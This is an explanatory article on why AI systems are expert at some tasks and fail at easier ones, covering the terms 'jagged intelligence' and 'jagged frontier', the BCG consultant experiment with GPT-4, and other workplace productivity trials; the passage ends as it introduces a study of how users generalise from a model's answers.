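# The jagged frontier: why AI systems are expert at some tasks and fail at easier ones

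## What "jagged" means and where the word came from

AI systems in 2026 do expert work in some fields and fail at tasks that children manage. In October, Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics questions that carry a million-dollar prize each, and then several hundred more open problems. Even if only some of these solutions survive checking, that is an extraordinary record. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, cites a leading model that solves graduate-level physics questions but reads a clock with hands correctly about half the time, according to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026).

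Jagged intelligence is the usual name for an AI system's mix of very strong and very weak skills, judged by human standards. The slightly older phrase "jagged frontier" refers to the boundary between tasks where AI help improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse, when that boundary does not match how hard people think the tasks are. Writers use the two phrases interchangeably. They also use "jagged" for local unreliability, where a system succeeds on one wording or instance of a task but fails on another that looks the same to a person. Much of the disagreement about jaggedness comes from confusing these three meanings.

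### How a language model is made and tested

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and produces a probability for each word that could come next. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", after which "deserved" should get a high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one.

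Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of building such a model. Engineers feed it text from web pages, books and video transcripts, and it repeatedly guesses the next word, which is hidden. After each guess, a separate program adjusts the model's parameters (the strengths of its internal connections, about 175 billion of them in OpenAI's GPT-3) to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody writes in rules for arithmetic or reading clocks, so any ability the model has at this point developed because it helped predict text.

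*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) reproduces this process at a scale small enough to inspect. Bhatia used the 15-puzzle, a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, which the player solves by sliding tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. He wrote boards and moves as strings of symbols, had a "teacher" algorithm solve a million random boards, and trained a small ChatGPT-type model only on those strings. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved, it played a few moves and then failed by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed the same way on a board that was already in order, and it had assigned a probability of over 97% to its first wrong moves.

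This is a difficulty inversion, in which a system passes a task that people find harder but fails one they find easier. The cause here is clearly a lack of training examples. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training games would contain, on average, a third of one such board. This toy example shows that ordinary training, without any bug, can produce both a near-perfect score and a failure at an easier task, but it can't establish why large commercial models fail where they do.

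To turn a pre-trained model into a usable assistant, companies train it further on conversations and instructions. They also pay people to pick the best of several responses, and use the results for more training. The large recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries a task, a program checks the result (for example, by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code), and training makes outputs like those that passed more likely. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called this the major new stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that models trained this way on mathematics and coding puzzles develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He added that this stage used computing power that laboratories had originally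 intended for pre-training.

The method depends on checking results automatically. Judgement tasks, such as drafting a business strategy, have no automatic check, so experts have to assess the results. The newest and most heavily funded stage of training therefore applies directly to some kinds of work and only indirectly to others, which is one reason people suspect it makes models more uneven.

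Researchers mostly test what a finished model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for a particular ability. GSM8K, for instance, contains over eight thousand elementary-school word problems. A system's skill profile is its scores across different abilities or kinds of task, and unevenness is how widely those scores spread on a chosen common scale. A benchmark score can mislead. Mitchell points to GPT-4, which did very well on programming questions from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier questions were in the training data.

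### Two coinages and an older paradox

The word "jagged" entered discussions of AI through a study of management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues compared consultants working with and without GPT-4. They found that access to GPT-4 improved the consultants' results on one set of tasks but worsened them on a task that seemed similarly difficult. They posted the paper in September 2023 and later published a revised version in a journal.

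That paper's definition of the frontier changed between versions. The 2023 abstract defined it by what AI could do, separating tasks "easily done by AI" from tasks outside its current capability. In the journal version, the frontier separates tasks where AI assistance improves people's performance from tasks where it worsens it. The later wording fits the experiment better because the researchers scored the consultants' work.

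Karpathy coined "jagged intelligence" in a post on X on 25 July 2024 to describe the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with very dumb ones. One model had just misjudged which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Others made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe or counted two r's in "barrier" (there are three). Image models could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. These examples describe models from 2024, not current ones. Karpathy did not think the problems were fundamental. He attributed them mostly to a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", meaning roughly that a model cannot reliably judge what it can and cannot do, and he expected better training to help.

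O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, concludes that the 2023 paper on consultants probably inspired Karpathy's coinage. Three minutes after Karpathy's post, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the paper, replied with a link to it. Twenty minutes later Karpathy answered that he was now doubting himself and might have come across it. O'Toole's conclusion seems likely, though the evidence is one good-humoured reply.

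Whatever its origin, Karpathy's phrase meant something different from the frontier in the consultant study. Finding that frontier requires comparing workers who use AI on a task with similar workers who don't, while jaggedness in Karpathy's sense only requires comparing a model's abilities with what people find hard. He also claimed that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood".

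Taken literally, that is too strong, since a brilliant mathematician can have no sense of direction. Mitchell claims only that in humans one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills, and this weaker claim is enough here. If a person can solve Olympiad problems, we can safely assume without testing that they can tell which of two decimals is larger, but we can't safely assume this of a model.

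Karpathy's sense has largely prevailed. By April 2025 Mollick himself was writing of "Jagged AGI", in a passage that Willison excerpted. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of a human mind.) He meant that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they were useful. A year later the phrase reached the general press. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), a New York Times article that The Indian Express also carried, contrasted AI systems that solved five of six problems at the International Math Olympiad with chatbots that told a software engineer to walk when he asked whether he should walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away.

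The underlying observation is decades older than either phrase. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning for far less time, so seeing and moving feel effortless to us even though they require an enormous amount of computation.

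The paradox fits some of today's failures well. Reading clock faces and solving jigsaw puzzles are both perception problems, and August (2026) found leading models shockingly bad at jigsaws in July 2026, in one person's informal test over a few hours. But Moravec drew a fairly clean line between two kinds of task, and people could plan around it. He would not have predicted trouble with 9.11 and 9.9, because arithmetic is what computers do most reliably. People noticed that language models failed at some tasks and succeeded at very similar ones on the same side of Moravec's line.

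### Three claims that share the word

So "jagged" can mean that AI help improves people's work on some tasks and worsens it on others, that a model's skills are unusually uneven by human standards, or that its answers flip between nearly identical prompts. None of these implies another, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a bookkeeper finds adding up invoices and reading handwritten receipts equally hard. Working alone, she gets 95 out of 100 right at each task.

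Tool A adds every invoice correctly and misreads every receipt, however its user words the request. She discovers this in a morning. She then gives it the invoices and handles the receipts herself, so its failures do her no harm.

Tool B gets 90 out of 100 right at both jobs, a little below her own level, so its profile is flat. It makes mistakes on the longest invoices and the faintest receipts, and rewording the request makes no difference. She notices a wrong total because the ledger doesn't balance, and redoes the sum, but she accepts a misread receipt because the result looks plausible. She ends up better at invoices and worse at receipts than she was without the tool.

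Tool C also gets 90 right at both jobs, but it makes different mistakes when she rewords the request. So she asks everything twice, in different words, and looks closely wherever the two answers disagree. That catches nearly all the errors in each job.

| | Tool alone (invoices / receipts) | Does rewording change the answer? | Bookkeeper's final result (invoices / receipts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | 95 / 95 |
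| Tool A | 100 / 0 | No | 100 / 95 |
| Tool B | 90 / 90 | No | 100 / 90 |
| Tool C | 90 / 90 | Yes | 99 / 99 |

Tool A has only jagged intelligence. Tool B is equally skilled at every task but still produces a jagged frontier, because the harm depends on which mistakes the bookkeeper can catch. Tool C has only local unreliability, which even helps her, because when its answers flip she knows where to check.

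Real systems can have all three faults at once, which is how people come to use "jagged" for one fault and then another. The consultants who used GPT-4, for example, tended to rely on it too much. That involves Tool B's fault as well as the limits of what GPT-4 could do. Mitchell describes an example of the third fault, an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size. All the models tested did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals.

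The distinction matters for reading evidence because a workplace trial measures the last column of the table and cannot by itself show how a model's skills are spread. Benchmark scores fill in the first column, but they don't show whether anyone's work will suffer.

### Uneven by what yardstick

Karpathy's post uses "by human standards" twice in one sentence, and the phrase matters to the meaning. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers instantly but cannot read a sentence, so its skills are far more uneven than ChatGPT's across the things people do. Yet people don't worry about this unevenness in calculators.

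Whether a system looks jagged depends partly on which tasks are chosen. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that every intelligent system, including humans, has blind spots, and that taking the human pattern as the standard favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People have a very limited working memory, calculate slowly, and cannot detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. By a computer's standards, people look jagged. Karpathy came to a similar view in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, where he wrote that human intelligence is also jagged, "in its own different way".

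Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and hold that any way of weighting all possible tasks into one scale of intelligence is arbitrary. That seems right about intelligence in general, but it matters less for the practical question of which parts of human work an AI system can take over. Anyone asking that question has good reason to score the system on the things people do, as long as they state that they are doing so.

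They also have to say which people they are comparing the system with. A human-relative score compares a system's score on a task with that of a stated group of people, and the choice of group can greatly change the result. When OpenAI tried an early model on grade-school word problems five years ago, the model scored 55% and children aged nine to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint. OpenAI's researchers also estimated that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. The model did nearly as well as the children, but little more than half as well as the researchers expected of a bright student. The same skill would look like a weakness in a profile based on the bright student but not in one based on the children.

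People also know what calculators are for. The economist Joshua Gans, in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, observes that all technologies are good at some things and bad at others, but "with AI, we don't know which is which". *Jagged intelligence*, a post on Salesforce's research blog, draws the same contrast with calculators and photo editors. This opacity is separate from unevenness, since Tool A was as uneven as a tool can be and yet completely transparent.

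*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to illustrate why it matters whether users can tell where a system is reliable. The bridge rests on pylons, and its spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is not. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A walker who will tolerate an average of no more than 6 metres should stay off. Doubling the number of pylons, which represents a bigger and better-trained model, cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge is then safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. A walker who can see the pylons can use even the original bridge, by crossing the short spans and avoiding the long ones. Calculator users already know which tasks their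 tool handles reliably. Gans assumes that AI users can't see the pylons at first, and his model predicts that they will be slow to learn where the pylons are when the range of tasks is wide.

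## The consulting experiment that introduced the jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment from the spring of 2023 in which researchers gave GPT-4 to some consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for a few hours of realistic work. The researchers had prepared 18 tasks that GPT-4 did well and one business case that it got wrong, a difference the consultants could not easily see. They then measured how GPT-4 changed the consultants' work on each.

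### Two groups and three conditions

BCG hires only about 1% of applicants. A total of 852 BCG consultants signed up for the experiment, and the 758 who finished it made up about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The researchers split them at random into two groups. One group of 385 people developed a new shoe, and the other 373 people advised a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in.

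Everyone first completed a similar exercise without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline score. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4 through a chat tool built for the company, or the same tool plus a prompting overview, which consisted of videos and documents on how to use it effectively. The tool used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. The consultants had a reason to try hard because the firm tied the exercise to a form of recognition that counts towards annual bonuses.

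| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks:** people | 130 | 129 | 126 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| **Brand case:** people | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

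### The shoe tasks

The shoe group had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market or sport and take it to launch. The 18 tasks included listing at least ten ideas, describing a prototype, dividing the market into segments, writing slogans, planning a focus group and drafting a press release. The last and longest task was to outline a 2,500-word magazine article about the whole process. An executive at a large footwear company told the researchers that the company follows almost exactly the same sequence.

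GPT-4 helped on every measure. Consultants with access to it completed 12.2% more tasks on average, a rise in the completion rate from 82% to around 92%. They also reached the last task about 25% sooner. The researchers measured speed by the time taken on the first 17 tasks because nobody could leave early.

To measure quality, the researchers hired ten MBA students, and three of them scored each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the task. Scores were 29.9% higher with GPT-4 alone than without it, and 33.9% higher with both GPT-4 and the overview.

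The MBA students who graded the answers may simply have liked the way GPT-4 writes, so the researchers tested for this in several ways. Controlling for spelling and grammar mistakes barely changed the result. Product-design students with experience of footwear regraded all 18 tasks, without knowing who had used AI, and found slightly larger gains than the MBA students had. But when design students rated the shoe ideas from the first task one at a time, for creativity only, the gain shrank to between 12% and 14%. So GPT-4 improved the ideas, but it seems to have improved the finished answers considerably more.

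Consultants with GPT-4 also produced ideas that were more alike than those of consultants without it. The 2023 working paper of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* measured this by using software to turn each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the lists. A hundred ChatGPT sessions with no human involved produced the most similar ideas. The quality scores don't measure this loss of variety, which matters to a firm that asks fifty consultants because it wants many different shoe ideas, though it may not matter to a firm that wants only one good shoe.

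Many consultants did very little to the text that GPT-4 gave them. For each submitted answer, the researchers found the most similar GPT-4 output in that person's session and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They then computed

retention = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text),

so that 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means that nothing survived. The most common average was about 0.87, which a person can reach by changing a few words. People who copied more also got higher scores. Either GPT-4's drafts were already better than what most consultants could make of them, or the heavy copiers had spent their effort on prompts and pasted the result only once it was good. The retention measure can't separate these explanations. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, summed up the practical lesson by observing that people gained most when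 they didn't try to improve the output.

### Did weaker consultants gain more?

The study is often cited as evidence that AI narrows differences in skill. The researchers split the consultants who had GPT-4 into a lower and an upper half by baseline score. Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the lower half improved on their baseline by 31% and the upper half by 11%. The working paper had reported 43% and 17%.

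These figures probably overstate the levelling. The baseline was a 30-minute exercise about inventing a drink. Someone who had a bad half hour or a harsh grader could land in the lower half, and would probably do better on the next exercise with or without AI. This effect, regression to the mean, could be large here. Across all 385 people, a consultant who scored a full point above a colleague on the drink exercise scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks, after allowing for which condition each was in. GPT-4 closing the gap may explain part of that weak relationship. Measuring how much would require splitting the consultants without AI in the same way and seeing how far their lower half improved, but the published comparison covers only people who had GPT-4.

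The overall spread of scores doesn't suggest levelling either. If GPT-4 had pulled everyone towards the same standard, final scores should have bunched together. Instead, the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from their average, rose from 0.45 without AI to 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview. People may have differed in how well they used the tool, which would widen the spread even while the gap between the original halves narrowed. Both halves clearly gained, but the claim that AI makes consultants more equal needs better evidence.

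### The brand case

The other 373 people received a case about Kleding, a company that sells under the brands Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. Its chief executive wants to know which single brand to invest in to increase revenue. Participants had a spreadsheet of financial results by brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, defended the choice and suggested ways to improve the brand.

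The researchers designed the case's spreadsheet to look complete, so that a person could reach a confident answer from the numbers alone. But a careful reader of the interviews would find details that changed how to interpret those numbers and led to a different brand. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions, data and interviews, it reached the wrong conclusion.

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants named the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the overview. These drops of 13.9 and 24.5 percentage points average 19.2. Combining the two GPT-4 groups gives nearly the same result. Their percentages correspond to 84 correct out of 119 and 75 out of 125, for a total of 159 out of 244, or 65.2%, which is 19.3 points lower than without AI.

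The share of consultants who got the case wrong more than doubled, from 15.5% without GPT-4 to about 35% with it. That drop in accuracy is larger than the one associated with being new to the job. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to get the case right than their more experienced colleagues.

Even so, roughly two-thirds of the people with GPT-4 got the answer right. Almost everyone offered GPT-4 in the experiment used it at least once, and anyone who pasted in the materials and accepted the result would probably have been wrong. Most of those who answered correctly must therefore have read the interviews themselves, overruled GPT-4 or guided it to a better answer. On balance, GPT-4 misled a little under a quarter of the people who would otherwise have been right.

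The working paper describes how some of them managed it. Consultants the researchers called "centaurs" divided the work between themselves and GPT-4. One, for example, worked out the recommendation alone and then had GPT-4 draft the memo, which keeps the benefit of its writing and avoids its faulty analysis. "Cyborgs" used GPT-4 throughout, but they asked it to check its work, pointed out contradictions and disagreed with it. The researchers had not yet worked out how either style affected performance.

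### The overview and the larger fall

Consultants who received an overview of how to use GPT-4 did worse on the brand case than those who had GPT-4 and no instruction, by 10.6 percentage points. This happened even though, according to BCG, the overview covered the technology's limitations.

That difference is less certain than the harm from GPT-4. Each of the two AI groups did worse than the group without AI by a margin that chance would very rarely produce. The gap between the two AI groups has a p-value of 0.082 in the published version, which means that if the overview made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 8% of such experiments. Researchers usually require less than 5%. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point of benefit to about 22 points of harm. So the overview probably made things worse, and it is very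 unlikely to have helped much.

The explanation reported in Fortune (McGlauflin, 2023) is that the 30-minute training made people overconfident. Consistent with this, consultants who received the training spent 26 minutes on the case, compared with 31 for those with GPT-4 alone and 38 for those without AI. The difference between the two AI groups is significant at the 5% level. The shorter time suggests that the trained consultants checked less, though they could also have been faster because they were better at prompting.

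The copying data point the same way. In the shoe group, people with the overview kept more of GPT-4's text than people without it, and keeping more was associated with better scores. Quality on the shoe tasks also rose more with GPT-4 and the overview than with GPT-4 alone. The overview may have taught people to use the tool better and to rely on it more. Both helped on the shoe tasks, but relying on it was a mistake in the brand case. This is a guess, since the retention figures come only from the shoe group, but it explains both results without assuming that the instruction was bad.

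A general warning that GPT-4 sometimes makes mistakes probably isn't enough, because people still won't know when it is making one. The BCG Henderson Institute reported that even participants who had been warned about wrong answers did not challenge the tool's output.

### Wrong answers that read well

BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment, and business students with grading experience, also scored each brand memo from 1 to 10 for how clear, persuasive and coherent it was. They did not know which brand was correct. Their scores were 17.9% higher for memos written with GPT-4 and 25.1% higher for those written with GPT-4 and the overview.

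The improvement held for people who had picked the wrong brand. Their memos averaged 5.3 without AI. GPT-4 added about 1.8 points, and GPT-4 with the overview about 1.4, after the researchers adjusted for baseline scores and personal characteristics. That puts the wrong memos written with AI at around 7, compared with an average of just under 6 for correct memos written without it.

A partner choosing between two memos on style alone would thus tend to prefer the wrong one. The size of this gap is uncertain, because only 20 people without AI got the case wrong, and they may differ in other ways from those who got it right. But GPT-4 raised the scores of right and wrong memos alike, so good writing was no longer much of a clue to good analysis. In BCG's own report on the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) give the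 tool's persuasiveness as one reason people struggle to notice when they are using it for the wrong task.

The working paper called this score "recommendation quality". The published version calls it "subjective coherence quality", which is clumsier but much better, because a recommendation to invest in the wrong brand is not high-quality even if it reads well.

### From 40% to 32%

Several numbers changed between the working paper and the version published in the journal Organization Science in March 2026, and people still quote both sets. The best known is the quality gain on the shoe tasks, which was more than 40% in the 2023 abstract.

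| Quality on the shoe tasks | 2023 working paper | 2026 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades per answer | 2 | 3 |
| No AI | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| GPT-4 | 5.66 (+38%) | 5.68 (+29.9%) |
| GPT-4 with overview | 5.85 (+42.5%) | 5.86 (+33.9%) |

The measured improvement from AI is smaller in the published version than in the 2023 version, almost entirely because the average score of consultants without AI rose by more than a quarter of a point. The scores of consultants who used AI hardly changed. In 2023, two graders, drawn from BCG staff and MBA students, scored each answer. In the published version, each answer has three grades, all from MBA students, who gave higher scores to work done without AI.

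The 32% is the better number to quote, because it uses more grades and comes from the peer-reviewed version. It is not very precise, though, because a percentage gain on a ten-point opinion scale depends heavily on how strictly graders score the unaided answers. The design students' grades in the same paper imply gains of about 36% and 39%. GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a grader, gave gains of only 17% and 19%, partly because it scored the unaided answers much more generously. GPT-4 improved the work by a lot under every set of grades.

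The 2023 abstract correctly stated that consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right on the brand case, but the abstract published in 2026 has "19% less likely". The body of the 2026 article still uses percentage points. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time. A figure 19% lower would be about 68%, but the true figure for consultants using AI is 65%. The BCG Henderson Institute wrote that people with GPT-4 performed 23% worse, which is the same result in relative terms, since the gap of 19.3 percentage points is about 23% of 84.5.

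### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could make capable, motivated professionals worse at a task close to their daily work. The drop in performance is hard to explain away because the random assignment was sound, the brand case had a definite answer, and participants were free to ignore the tool. When the researchers also had GPT-4 mark the memos for correctness, it agreed with the human markers in over 97% of cases.

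The study can't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers tested both sets of tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and revised them several times until the shoe tasks fell inside the frontier and the brand case fell outside it. The split of eighteen tasks inside and one outside therefore can't be used to estimate the proportions in a consultant's normal week. That would require a random sample of tasks from real projects. In the published version, the researchers acknowledge that relying on a single outside task is an inherent limitation.

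There is weak evidence that such tasks were uncommon. The researchers write in the working paper that they had difficulty finding one that consultants would reliably do better than AI, because GPT-4 was so capable. But they were looking for a self-contained exercise that fits in an hour and comes with all its documents. Their search would not have turned up failures in consulting work that depends on knowing the client or noticing that a document is missing.

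The frontier is jagged only if the tasks where AI does harm aren't simply the ones people judge to be harder. The study's support for this is its designers' aim of making the two sets of tasks comparably complex. The researchers also surveyed 11 managing directors and partners at BCG, but these executives confirmed that the skills involved matter for the job, not that the two sets were comparably complex. The researchers planned the comparisons in advance, but the plan they registered before the experiment didn't include the idea of a jagged frontier. They settled on that description later, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

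The researchers also scored the two sides differently. They scored the shoe tasks by how good the answers seemed to graders, since there is no single correct slogan or prototype, but they scored the brand case mainly by whether the answer was right. If they had judged the brand memos only by how well they read, GPT-4 would have improved them by 18% to 25%, and the case would have looked like another success. Some of the shoe answers may also have contained bad advice that nobody could detect, such as a market segment that wouldn't buy the shoe. The one task where GPT-4 did harm was also the only one with a checkable answer, so the experiment can't show whether the harm appeared there because the task was beyond GPT-4's abilities or because errors could be detected.

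The brand memos are the most direct evidence for one of the study's broader claims, that AI can both help and harm the same piece of work. Nobody did both the shoe tasks and the brand case, so comparing those shows only that similar groups fared differently. In the memos, AI helped people write better but led the same people to make worse choices within the same hour.

The results may also reflect the setting. All the participants were early in their careers at a single elite firm, BCG, which doesn't reward its staff for finishing ahead of a deadline. The researchers note that the effects may differ substantially where faster work is directly rewarded or where workers must explicitly trade accuracy against speed.

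These findings all concern GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. The 2026 publication adds new graders and new analysis but reports no trial with a later model, and it notes that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Rerunning the brand case with a current model would be easy and worthwhile, but readers could easily make too much of a good result. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 failed it, so switching to nearly any other model could only look like progress. A fair rerun would give the new model the old case and then repeat the original search for tasks that consultants get right and the model gets wrong. If that search took much longer than it did in 2023, that would be better evidence that the frontier had moved than a correct answer about Kleding.

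## Other workplace trials, and whether users can tell where AI will fail

Several other workplace studies have found that AI helps some people and hinders others. But most of them gave everyone the same kind of work, so they are better evidence about which workers AI hinders than about which tasks it hinders them on.

### Customer service

The best-known study of AI in customer support is *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. AI made support agents 14% more productive on average and novices 34% more productive, according to the summary in *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026). Gans notes that the effect also varied with the type of problem. These averages show that AI helped some agents more than others, but not that it made anyone's work worse. Experienced agents may have gained less because they already knew most of what the AI suggested.

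*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that top-performing agents did worse with AI in a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. They took longer to respond, and immediate repeat contacts from their customers increased. Having no room to improve can't explain why they did worse, because an agent with nothing to learn from the tool could ignore it and do as well as before. The paper suggests that the effect depends on how well the tool fits agents' established routines.

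### Programmers who were slower and felt faster

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, also found losses among experts. Its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), involved 16 programmers and 246 tasks from mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

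They took 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Outside economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect is firmer, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they overestimated AI's benefit by 22 percentage points.

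Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that 96 Google engineers finished a complex task significantly faster with AI, the opposite of METR's result. The Google researchers set the task, whereas METR's programmers chose theirs from projects they knew well. Someone who already knows where a fix belongs has less to gain from an assistant and may lose time explaining the project to it. That could explain the difference, but it is only a guess, because the trials also used different tools.

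METR's finding of a slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

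The true saving is probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. METR believes that programmers gain more from AI in early 2026 than they did a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

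The programmers removed many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so researchers can't use the remaining tasks to find the jagged frontier, where AI stops helping and starts doing harm.

METR later piloted a design that gives people less reason to withhold tasks. Everyone gets an AI model and the same job, speeding up a model-training script. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this compares two models on one task, so it can't show whether AI help becomes harmful elsewhere.

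### Varying the kind of task

A trial at IG Group, a derivatives trading firm, comes closer to the consulting experiment because it gave the same people two kinds of work. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes how Iavor Bojinov of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested whether AI lets people do other people's jobs. Their 78 participants, who included web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists, planned an article and then wrote it. With AI, people from different occupations planned about equally well, but the technology specialists struggled to write the article even with AI's help.

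So AI helped outsiders match experts at outlining an article but not at writing one. One possible reason is that outsiders can judge an outline more easily than a finished article. This result differs from the brand case in the consulting experiment, where people did worse with AI than they would have without it.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) provides survey evidence on a wider range of work, covering 156 activities that at least 30 respondents each had chosen. The average respondent saved time on 140 of them and lost time on ten, mostly physical coordination and handling customer complaints. The largest saving was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. Some activities had so few respondents that a few averages could be slightly negative by chance. Handling complaints is also part of customer support, where *Generative AI at Work* found a gain of 14%, so where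 harm appears depends on how finely researchers divide the work.

Surveys also rely on people's estimates of how long a job would have taken without AI. METR (2026), introducing its own survey, says the method's most severe problem is that respondents have difficulty with complex quantitative questions. The programmers who mistakenly thought AI had sped them up are a good example of this difficulty.

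### Why a trial can't isolate the model

As in the bookkeeper example, the result of a workplace trial depends on the user as well as the model. Suppose people working alone get a task right 80% of the time and a model gets it right 60% of the time. If they accept every answer from the model, their accuracy falls by 20 points. If they accept a random quarter of its answers and do the remaining tasks themselves, it falls by five points. If they can spot every wrong answer and redo those tasks at their usual standard, it rises to 92% (60 + 0.8 × 40). Three trials of the same model on the same task could find serious harm, slight harm and a clear benefit.

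METR's first trial leaves unclear whether the models wrote poor code or the programmers kept asking for help with jobs they could have done faster alone. The programmers believed AI was saving them time, which would at least explain why they kept using it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the model alone on the same tasks and record which of its answers people accept.

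Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, studied the user's part more directly by randomly assigning people to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model helped on average. Gains were predicted by "AI interaction competence", the ability to elicit, filter and verify a model's output, but not by grades or prior knowledge. People with little of this competence gained little or did worse. Because it can't be assigned at random, it may stand in for something else, such as patience. But results varied less when the researchers supplied concept maps, which suggests that working in a structured way can partly make up for the missing skill.

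### What people infer from one answer

Checking every answer would use up much of the time AI saves, so users have to guess where a model is reliable from the few answers they have checked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this guess. Their term for the rule people follow is the "human generalization function".

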